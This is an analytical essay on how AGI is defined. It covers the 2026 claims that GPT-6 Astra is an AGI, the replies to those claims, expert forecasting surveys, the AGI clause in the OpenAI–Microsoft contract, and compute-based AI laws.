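Commander Data remembers what happened in earlier episodes. He is also the same individual in every episode, which is a separate feature. Human-level definitions require memory, but none of the main definitions requires a single self that continues through time. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition comes closest because it requires self-understanding, but a system could understand what it is and how it works without lasting beyond one conversation.

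Most current agents continue earlier work by using notes stored in the harness. The network does not change during use, and it may be serving thousands of other people at the same time, in conversations that have no access to one another.

It is therefore unclear what the agent's "self" would be. Suppose an accounting firm's agent has kept notes on its clients for a year, and the firm replaces the underlying model with a newer one but keeps the notes. The agent still remembers every client, but it writes in a different style and makes different mistakes. The firm then starts ten copies from the same notes, and by evening each copy has different memories of the day. Human memory, character and body normally stay together, so people rarely have to decide which of them makes someone the same person.

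Drexler contrasts organisms, which must exist continuously, with engineered systems, which need not. Developers can start a program when they need it and stop it afterwards. They can also pool experience, so that one self-driving car benefits from millions of miles that other cars have driven. Such a system could learn more than any individual, even though it would not be an individual itself.

Memory tasks like those of Hendrycks and colleagues can test whether an agent remembers what it needs. No similar test could determine whether the ten copies are one agent or ten, because the firm already knows how it made them and what each one remembers, and only has to decide how to count them.

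## Whether AGI has already arrived

People have announced the arrival of AGI several times since 2023. Two essays make the best case that it has arrived. Both base their arguments on what language models can do, so the arguments don't depend on whether the models are conscious or have a lasting self.

### The argument from generality

In the autumn of 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that current language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Peter Norvig is a Stanford computer scientist and former director of research at Google. They wrote that earlier AI systems performed tasks engineers had chosen in advance, while language models could deal with any topic people had written about online and with many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support. The models could also handle images and sometimes sound, work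 in dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained to do.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this ability to take instructions especially important. One of their examples is the made-up word "equiantonyms", which means pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as wet and dry but not hot and cold. A model that can find such pairs from the description alone is doing a task its designers never thought of. The range of possible tasks then widens from what the training text contained to anything a person can describe.

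Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, a computer built in 1945, to answer the objection that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. Later computers are far faster and more reliable, but people still recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 as the first AGIs in the same way. They wrote that a system with every flaw fixed would be a superintelligence.

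The comparison works if AGI requires only generality, but less well if AGI also requires a standard of performance, because a system can attempt a task without doing it properly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, if it can be put into words and has a measurable result. But Morris and colleagues found the same generation of models competent at only a few tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wrote that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a single yes or no, which fits badly with their title's unqualified claim that AGI has arrived.

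Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four reasons why people resisted their conclusion: healthy doubts about tests, loyalty to other theories of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. The last three are mostly about the doubters' motives, and someone with a poor motive can still have a good argument. They did directly answer one argument, that a true AGI must use explicit symbols and logic. They replied that a system's design doesn't matter if it passes a well-constructed test, and that critics who think passing is not enough should improve the test. Most definitions of AGI also disregard a system's design. But this approach makes the verdict depend heavily on the tests, and they conceded that a model could pass a law exam without being fit to practise law.

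In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) replied that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true. He recalled that weeks earlier Sam Altman had announced, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, then had taken it back within hours.

### The argument from comparison with people

By February 2026 the models were much better, and a philosopher, a linguist and two data science specialists at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case in *Nature*. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too" (quoted in Erika Johnson's description of the argument for the university).

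They begin by removing requirements that no person meets. General intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, because experts make mistakes in their own fields. It doesn't have to cover everything, because no individual can do every cognitive task. It need not work as a human brain does, and it need not exceed human ability. They then assess the models as people assess one another, by looking at increasingly demanding evidence:

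- *Turing-test level.* The system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- *Expert level.* It wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves problems at PhD level in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
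- *Superhuman level.* It makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two levels, and they do not require the third for AGI because few people reach it. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that AI has now begun to reach the third level.

They also reply to common objections. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories and biases. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Some critics say that models only recombine patterns from their training text, which implies that they should fail at truly new problems. The proofs are strong evidence against this, at least in mathematics, because nobody had written down the answers before.

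The argument is strongest against people who expect an AGI to know everything, since, as Chen and colleagues rightly observe, no individual can do everything. Its main weakness is that it relies on impressive abilities, which a machine can have without the ordinary ones. We can safely assume that a person who wins an olympiad medal will remember tomorrow whom they met today. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which almost every person can do.

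Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* comment confuses high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. They add that flexibility has historically been central to the idea of AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) instead criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from the phrase "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The first is an everyday phrase that could apply to a fairly ordinary mind, but the second has acquired stricter meanings, including the ability to do most paid work, so evidence for the first may not be enough for the second.

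### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presented the claim alongside the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Brockman did not apply.

Brockman's claim was less definite than many headlines suggested, including that of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, and that people might later date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras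 Tour*, quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman explained his thinking further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way. He thought AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with Astra, the model before it or the model after it. This is a prediction about what people will believe. Like the Bay Area in Irving's comparison, an "era" of this kind has no exact edge, so no test result could show that Brockman had the date wrong.

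Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier times that Huang had said AGI was here. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that standard. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this would remain hypothetical until someone did it with an AI model or an agent did it alone.

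Even a billion-dollar company would be weak evidence, because its value would also depend on luck and on what investors wanted that year. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig raised a similar doubt about a proposal to test AI by whether it could turn $100,000 into $1 million online, because they thought it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist".

### The replies

Marcus answered Huang by asking about Huang's financial incentive and pointing to ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Roytburg mentions three: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight or more tasks as strong evidence of generality.

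A list with a pass mark is much easier to apply than a phrase such as "human-level". Roytburg presents the tasks as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, while nearly all can follow a comedy. The pass mark counts failure at either task equally, even though failing at the screenplay would show that a machine is not an exceptional writer and failing at the comedy would reveal a gap that most people don't have.

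Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He was confident that people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it fails. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected to the "economically valuable" standard, saying that it depends on what a society chooses to reward and puts productivity ahead of care and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, at what tasks and with what tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI, because she thinks there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good reason neither to accept the claim nor to call it false.

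Goertzel complained that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. This is a demanding standard, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would satisfy most human-level definitions of AGI.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", although he found the models astounding. He had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He would look for evidence of AGI in real (after-inflation) interest rates, which he expects to rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth. They are nowhere near the 10 per cent or so that the boldest growth forecasts from AI companies would imply. But interest rates reflect investors' expectations for the economy, and a machine could be able to do most jobs before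 investors noticed or firms used it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less enthusiastic about the term AGI than the company's president. According to Information Age, Altman called it an "irrelevant marketing term" before the launch and said declaring its arrival would have no significance, though he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

Nearly everyone in this exchange has something to gain. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to go public, and Walsh said that it needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia sells AI chips. Agüera y Arcas worked for Google, which had its own language model. Among the doubters, Marcus has argued for years that neural networks alone are not enough, so an AGI made from them would count against him. Goertzel develops a rival design. Rebecca Johnson works on AI evaluation and governance, which matter more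 if benchmarks can't settle the question. Walsh and the San Diego academics have less obvious financial interests, but a bold statement either way brings attention. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show whether any of them are true.

### Astra judged by each reading

The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, compared the claims with the public evidence a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, so it compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed.

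Astra's scores were uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. It also scored 57.2 per cent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Nobody had directly evaluated it on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

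The table applies the main definitions of AGI to this evidence. It leaves out whole brain emulation because Astra is not a copy of anyone's brain, and few people think an AGI has to be one.

| Reading | What it counts | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for general intelligence | The builders' aim | AGI is OpenAI's stated goal | Yes | Any standard of ability |
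| Generality alone | The range of tasks it can do at least passably | Mathematics, coding, games, circuit design, office software | Yes, as for earlier models | A minimum level of skill |
| As general as one person | Conversation, expert problems, practical reasoning | Near-perfect on very hard mathematics, good results in several sciences | Yes, by the Nature comment's standard | Ordinary abilities the standard leaves out, such as lasting memory |
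| Success across environments | Legg and Hutter's score | Nobody can calculate the score | None possible | A threshold and an agreed set of environments |
| Efficient learning | New skill gained from limited experience | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, in its best set-up | Yes for small games, otherwise open | Tests of open-ended skills |
| Levels of AGI | Performance on most non-physical tasks, compared with skilled adults | Excellent in mathematics, uneven elsewhere | At least Emerging; Competent not shown | Comparisons with skilled people on most tasks |
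| Human-level in every ability | Results for ten separate abilities | Results for some abilities only | Not shown | A complete profile, especially for memory |
| Most economically valuable work | Autonomous work that is better than people's | 72.6% on computer use, 41.4% on office tasks, about 65% of Epoch AI's standards for its own staff | No | Reliable work without supervision, and physical work if it counts |
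| Superintelligence | Far better than people in virtually all domains | Outstanding in mathematics, fails many office tasks | No | Most domains |

The "no" for economically valuable work is based more on Epoch AI's tests with real work than on the benchmark scores. The "not shown" for human-level ability is a weaker verdict than "no". Astra would probably score well above GPT-5's 57 per cent on the full set of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, because GPT-5 lost some of its marks on working out unstated rules, at which Astra excels. Whether Astra would get any marks for storing memories depends on whether notes saved in a harness count as memory.

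Later models don't change the verdicts much. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had both improved on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score under standard conditions, which strengthens the case under the learning definition. But in Epoch AI's November test, neither met the standard for employees on any task.

### Which system is on trial

Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. As the AGI Society points out, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra formalised and verified it. The timing made the proof look like evidence for Huang's claim that AGI had arrived with Astra, but it is better evidence of what OpenAI's research systems can do.

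The AGI Society's own comparison also uses evidence from other systems. It relies on results from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain by its design. Relying on a weaker predecessor is safer than relying on a stronger relative, because a new model usually keeps the abilities of the old one. But it may lose some, and only testing the new model can show whether it has.

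The name "Astra" can refer to the network alone or to the network together with its software, and the choice of software made a large difference to its score on ARC-AGI-3. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole system, including its tools. Brockman takes a similar view of memory. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that never stops learning, Brockman replied that whether memories sit inside the network or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn from its users and adapt to them. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the scratchpad a workaround.

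Extra software doesn't always help, though. Brockman said that OpenAI had spent much of the year writing guides to show its models how to do things correctly, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse. A test could therefore underestimate Astra by including the guides or by leaving out memory software.

If tools count, it is hard to say where the system ends. Suppose a company has one model that is excellent at law and another that is excellent at chemistry, and an employee decides which of them gets each job. The employee is doing part of the work, so the company can't claim that either model, or the pair, is as general as their combined results suggest. A fairer rule would count the models as one system only if a customer could hand over any task without knowing which model would do it. By this rule, the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was not part of Astra in September,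 because Astra's users had no access to it.

### One claim under five kinds of definition

In June 2026, before Astra's release, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. It compared the claim with five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that only one family could support it.

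- *Task performance.* The claim can succeed, provided that people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough.
- *Economic value.* There is no verdict without evidence that machines can replace workers across much of the economy.
- *Levels of AGI.* The claim fails, because the models assessed reached only the Emerging level.
- *Human mental abilities.* It fails, because GPT-5 had serious gaps, especially in memory.
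- *Efficient learning.* It fails, because the entries in the 2025 ARC contest did poorly.

A sixth position, that AGI has no single proper definition, gives no verdict at all.

The analysis also explains why the claim sounds stronger than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a system to match "a well-educated adult" across all ten abilities. The claim uses the same phrase but means only that the machine outperforms such an adult at many tasks. A system could beat graduates at 80 out of 100 tasks and still lack an ability that every graduate has, if the other 20 tasks all require remembering something overnight.

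A single researcher wrote the claim, grouped the definitions and scored them. He got the same basic split with a second grouping, but acknowledges that this does not replace an independent check. Readers can still easily confirm the split from the definitions themselves, because one rule is based on counting wins and the other on finding gaps.

The ARC scores have since risen sharply, but the performance and human-abilities families of definitions still conflict because their rules differ. The conflict would end only if a system had no serious gaps left in its abilities.

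### Shifting goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that doubters move the goalposts. After machines passed versions of the Turing test, critics said it had never been a good test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that devising new tests was useful, but that newer models were passing them so quickly that critics might wait a few weeks before calling AI "hype" again. The June paper considers a related complaint, that demanding lasting memory from a system that already does most of a graduate's paid work sets the bar too high for any near-term system to pass.

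Replacing a test is different from changing what it is meant to show. If the questions in a driving test leak, examiners can write new ones without changing what they mean by a competent driver, but they change the standard if they decide after seeing the results that a competent driver must also be able to repair an engine. AI researchers often have good reason to replace a test, because developers train their models to do well on it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves accept this, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

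The June paper proposes a fair rule for changing an AGI threshold, which is to set the threshold in advance, record any revisions, and apply them only to future results. By this rule, ARC Prize did not change its standard unfairly when it declined to call Astra an AGI, since it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus and Brundage also drew up their ten tasks before Astra existed. If Marcus adds an eleventh task after Astra's successors complete eight, he will have changed the standard unfairly.

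The standard for AGI can also be lowered. In March, Huang's standard was a billion-dollar company, but he declared success in September without mentioning it. OpenAI's charter still defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but its president announced an "AGI era" while calling AGI fuzzy, and did not show that Astra meets the charter's definition. Lowering a standard attracts fewer complaints than raising one, perhaps because it doesn't deny anyone a success they expected to claim.

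### Disagreements over facts and over words

If two people would still disagree about whether AGI has arrived after accepting all the same test results, they disagree about what the term means. Chen and colleagues could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a model wins olympiad medals and can't remember yesterday's conversation. They would still give different verdicts because they disagree about whether AGI requires memory, and no further experiment on that model would settle that. Rebecca Johnson's questions about "smarter than humans" are also about words, and OpenAI could answer them by writing a better definition.

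Walsh's promise to eat his hat is different, because it depends on a fact. Someone could collect a few hundred things that most eight-year-olds can do, remove any that need a body, and test Astra on the rest. If Astra failed at five, Walsh would not have to eat his hat, and Astra would not have matched all human cognitive abilities. But Chen and colleagues could accept that result and still call Astra an AGI, since they don't require it to do everything. Under ARC Prize's definition, the five failures would mean that Astra is not an AGI.

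In their reply to the Nature comment, Marcus and his co-authors make claims about both the facts and the meaning of "AGI". The factual question is whether high benchmark scores carry over to unfamiliar situations, and trials on real work are beginning to answer it. The other question is whether "AGI" should mean that kind of flexibility. Here Marcus and his co-authors appeal to history, which partly supports them because Goertzel and Pennachin's definition required a machine to solve problems its makers had not anticipated. But that definition did not require human-level performance, so it also supports those who think a flexible machine can be an AGI even if it is worse than humans at many things.

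Some of the most important evidence is still missing. Nobody has published a comparison of Astra with a representative sample of people across all the main mental abilities. Epoch AI's tests don't measure how much better a model would do if colleagues corrected it. It is also unclear whether a system that relies on notes can keep learning a job for a year, as an employee does, or whether the notes eventually become too long or muddled to use.

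## What depends on the definition in forecasts, contracts and law

The definition of AGI matters most when a forecast, contract or law relies on it. Forecasters need one to specify which event they are predicting, and two companies once made rights worth billions of dollars depend on whether AGI had arrived. Legislators have mostly kept the term out of statutes.

### Two questions in one survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The survey used two definitions of machines overtaking people. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" arrives when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. For both, the researchers told respondents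 to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

The combined forecast gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Two earlier surveys had found similar gaps. In the table, the 2016 survey's date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. The other dates come from Grace and colleagues.

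| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Taken literally, these dates are in the wrong order. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation, so the second event should come no later than the first.

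"Every occupation" is a strict condition, because a single job that is hard to automate can delay the date. If each of 100 occupations independently had a 99 per cent chance of being automatable by a certain year, the chance that all of them were would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But "every task" is at least as strict, since there are far more tasks than occupations, so strictness can't explain why the task date is earlier.

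Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of manual work and patients, which the word "task" alone does not bring to mind. Some respondents may also have taken full automation to mean that firms had adopted the machines.

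That last mistake is easy to make. A RAND report by Sarma and colleagues says the 2116 estimate covers economic deployment as well as capability, but the question explicitly excluded deployment. Language models drafted most of the report, but people checked it.

The two forecasts are much closer at the 10 per cent probability level, which they reach by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. This fits the idea that thinking about particular jobs makes people expect a few of them to take a very long time to automate.

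Forecasts also vary when the definition stays the same. Half the survey's respondents estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. The first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the second gave it the same chance within 34 years. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest.

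These dates reflect what researchers thought in 2023. The same researchers expected AI to need 17 years to wire a new house, 22 to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in less than three. They misjudged which tasks would be hardest, and a date for "every task" depends entirely on the hardest ones. Still, 2047 isn't necessarily too late, because AI can't yet wire a new house.

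### Later forecasts and the rules that settle them

Smaller changes of wording can matter as much as the choice between tasks and occupations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can "collectively" do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. A large collection of narrow programs could meet this definition, even if it failed at almost a tenth of the tasks. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the definition also names a year, so its standard does not change as jobs change.

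By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fell in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues' own definition requires most economically valuable work to be done at or above the human level, which is much easier to satisfy than "every task better and more cheaply". A forecast of 2035 under their definition is therefore compatible with one of 2047 under the stricter one. They add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data.

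Forecasting sites have to be more exact, because someone must eventually decide which forecasters were right. They publish resolution rules, the written conditions under which a question closes. Metaculus, one of the best-known sites, has two long-running questions about AGI. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize
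- score at least 90 per cent on a set of sentences whose pronouns can only be understood with common sense
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game, so a bundle of separate programs does not qualify.

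The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and to score at least 90 per cent on a set of programming problems. The system must also average 90 per cent on exam questions from many subjects, with no subject below 75 per cent, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

These rules combine several readings of AGI. The limit on hours of play tests how quickly a system learns, the minimum for each subject prevents strong subjects from making up for weak ones, and the car requires physical skill. Such precise rules also have drawbacks. A language model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly read more than ten SAT exams, so it could get full marks and still fail the condition. The model car could delay the resolution of the stronger question for years after machines had surpassed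 people at everything done on a screen, or simply until someone ran the test.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on the two sets of rules shortened from about 50 years to about five years as of 2025, even where the rules involve a robot. The rules did not become looser over that time, so the change reflects forecasters' new opinions about the machines.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

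Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The same announcement described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person.

The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used a different definition. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. A system could easily meet the definition in the announcement or the one in the contract without meeting both. One with expert knowledge of twelve sciences that needed constant supervision might fit the announcement, but it would lack the high autonomy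 the contract requires. A system that did most ordinary jobs better than people would meet the contract's definition, but if it wasn't a world expert in anything, it would not fit the announcement.

In late 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's description of its own structure, under which the board of its nonprofit parent would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. The board then had six members, three of them OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle.

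This made sense for a charity that wanted to prevent one company from controlling AGI. But it also let one party to a contract end the other's rights by making a finding that outsiders could not check. Fortune (2025) writes that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

The best-known version of the clause comes from press reports, not from either company's public statements. In December 2024 the news site The Information described a 2023 agreement, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents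 this profit requirement as an addition to a definition much like the charter's, so a system might have had to satisfy both.

The condition is reasonable for an investor, because Microsoft could not lose access to the technology before the technology was able to repay it. But the condition is less definite than it looks, because it is about the *ability* to generate the profits. Someone would have had to estimate future earnings, which depend on prices and competitors as well as on what the system can do. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

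In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, so OpenAI would no longer make the final decision. Neither company said in the announcement who would choose the panel or what test it would apply. The verdict would also matter less than before, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

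The panel's confirmation of AGI would still end three things: OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Those research rights would otherwise last through 2030. If the panel had confirmed AGI in 2027, for example, Microsoft would have lost them up to three years early but kept its rights to the models for another five years.

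In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed. They replaced the arrangement two months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

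The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports this. The inference is sound for the announced terms, because each right that had depended on AGI now either depends on a date or no longer exists.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
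| 2019 contract | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board, by its own account in 2023 | Any right to the AGI itself |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors, perhaps on top of the charter's definition | OpenAI | Any right to the AGI itself |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the announcement does not give | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusive access through Azure, shared revenue, research rights |
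| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nobody | Nothing |

When OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, his words therefore had no announced effect on Microsoft's rights. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have ended some of those rights. OpenAI's *Our structure*, its current account of who controls the company, no longer gives the board the task of deciding whether AGI has been reached.

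### Amazon's investment and Musk's lawsuit

AGI may also have appeared in an agreement with the opposite effect. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that to follow later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report, made during negotiations, that the later money could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would have to pay after either a listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition the public version leaves out.

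Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". Read literally, this rules out a clause like Microsoft's but not a payment that starts when OpenAI reaches AGI. If the missing definition does refer to AGI, OpenAI would for two months have had two agreements under which it gained from reaching AGI, keeping more of its revenue under one and receiving new money under the other. That would have been a good reason to have someone other than OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI.

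Musk's lawsuit, in which the 2019 contract came to light, accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so the term came up throughout the trial. But The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. A court can decide whether a company broke a promise about how it would pursue AGI without deciding what AGI is, but it would have had to decide what AGI is to settle a dispute over whether Microsoft's licence had ended.

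### Laws based on computing power and revenue

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term AGI. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition requires both generality and performance, but "competently" is a low bar, and the law does not compare models with people. The definition covers a mediocre chatbot but not a program that only plays chess, however well it plays.

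Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer whose model passes that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

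California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to broadly trained, general models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would fall under the strictest European rules for models but would not be a frontier model in either state.

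Revenue identifies the companies that can afford to write safety plans and report incidents, but it does not indicate how intelligent a machine is. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, roughly indicates ability. It is useful mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins and inspectors can check it against records. If a law's duties instead began when a company built AGI, the company could not know beforehand whether they would apply. Leading models would already be covered under the standard of the *Nature* comment, which accepts expert performance without lasting memory, but not under OpenAI's charter. A company could spend years in court over which standard the legislature meant.

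But compute can be a misleading guide to ability. Better training methods produce the same ability from fewer operations, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time. The threshold also ignores changes made after training. For example, the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 added no operations to its training. California's legislature anticipated some of these problems and required a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

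President Trump's order to call AI "Super Intelligence" changed no company's legal duties, because it left the definitions in the statutes alone.

### What a definition needs before rights can depend on it

When a definition determines who owns or owes something, it needs a test that both sides can apply, a judge who does not profit from the answer, and a rule for revising the test when it becomes outdated. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a similar audit, which covers who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the definition. The paper compares a definition of AGI written by an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically good, but the public has reason to distrust it.

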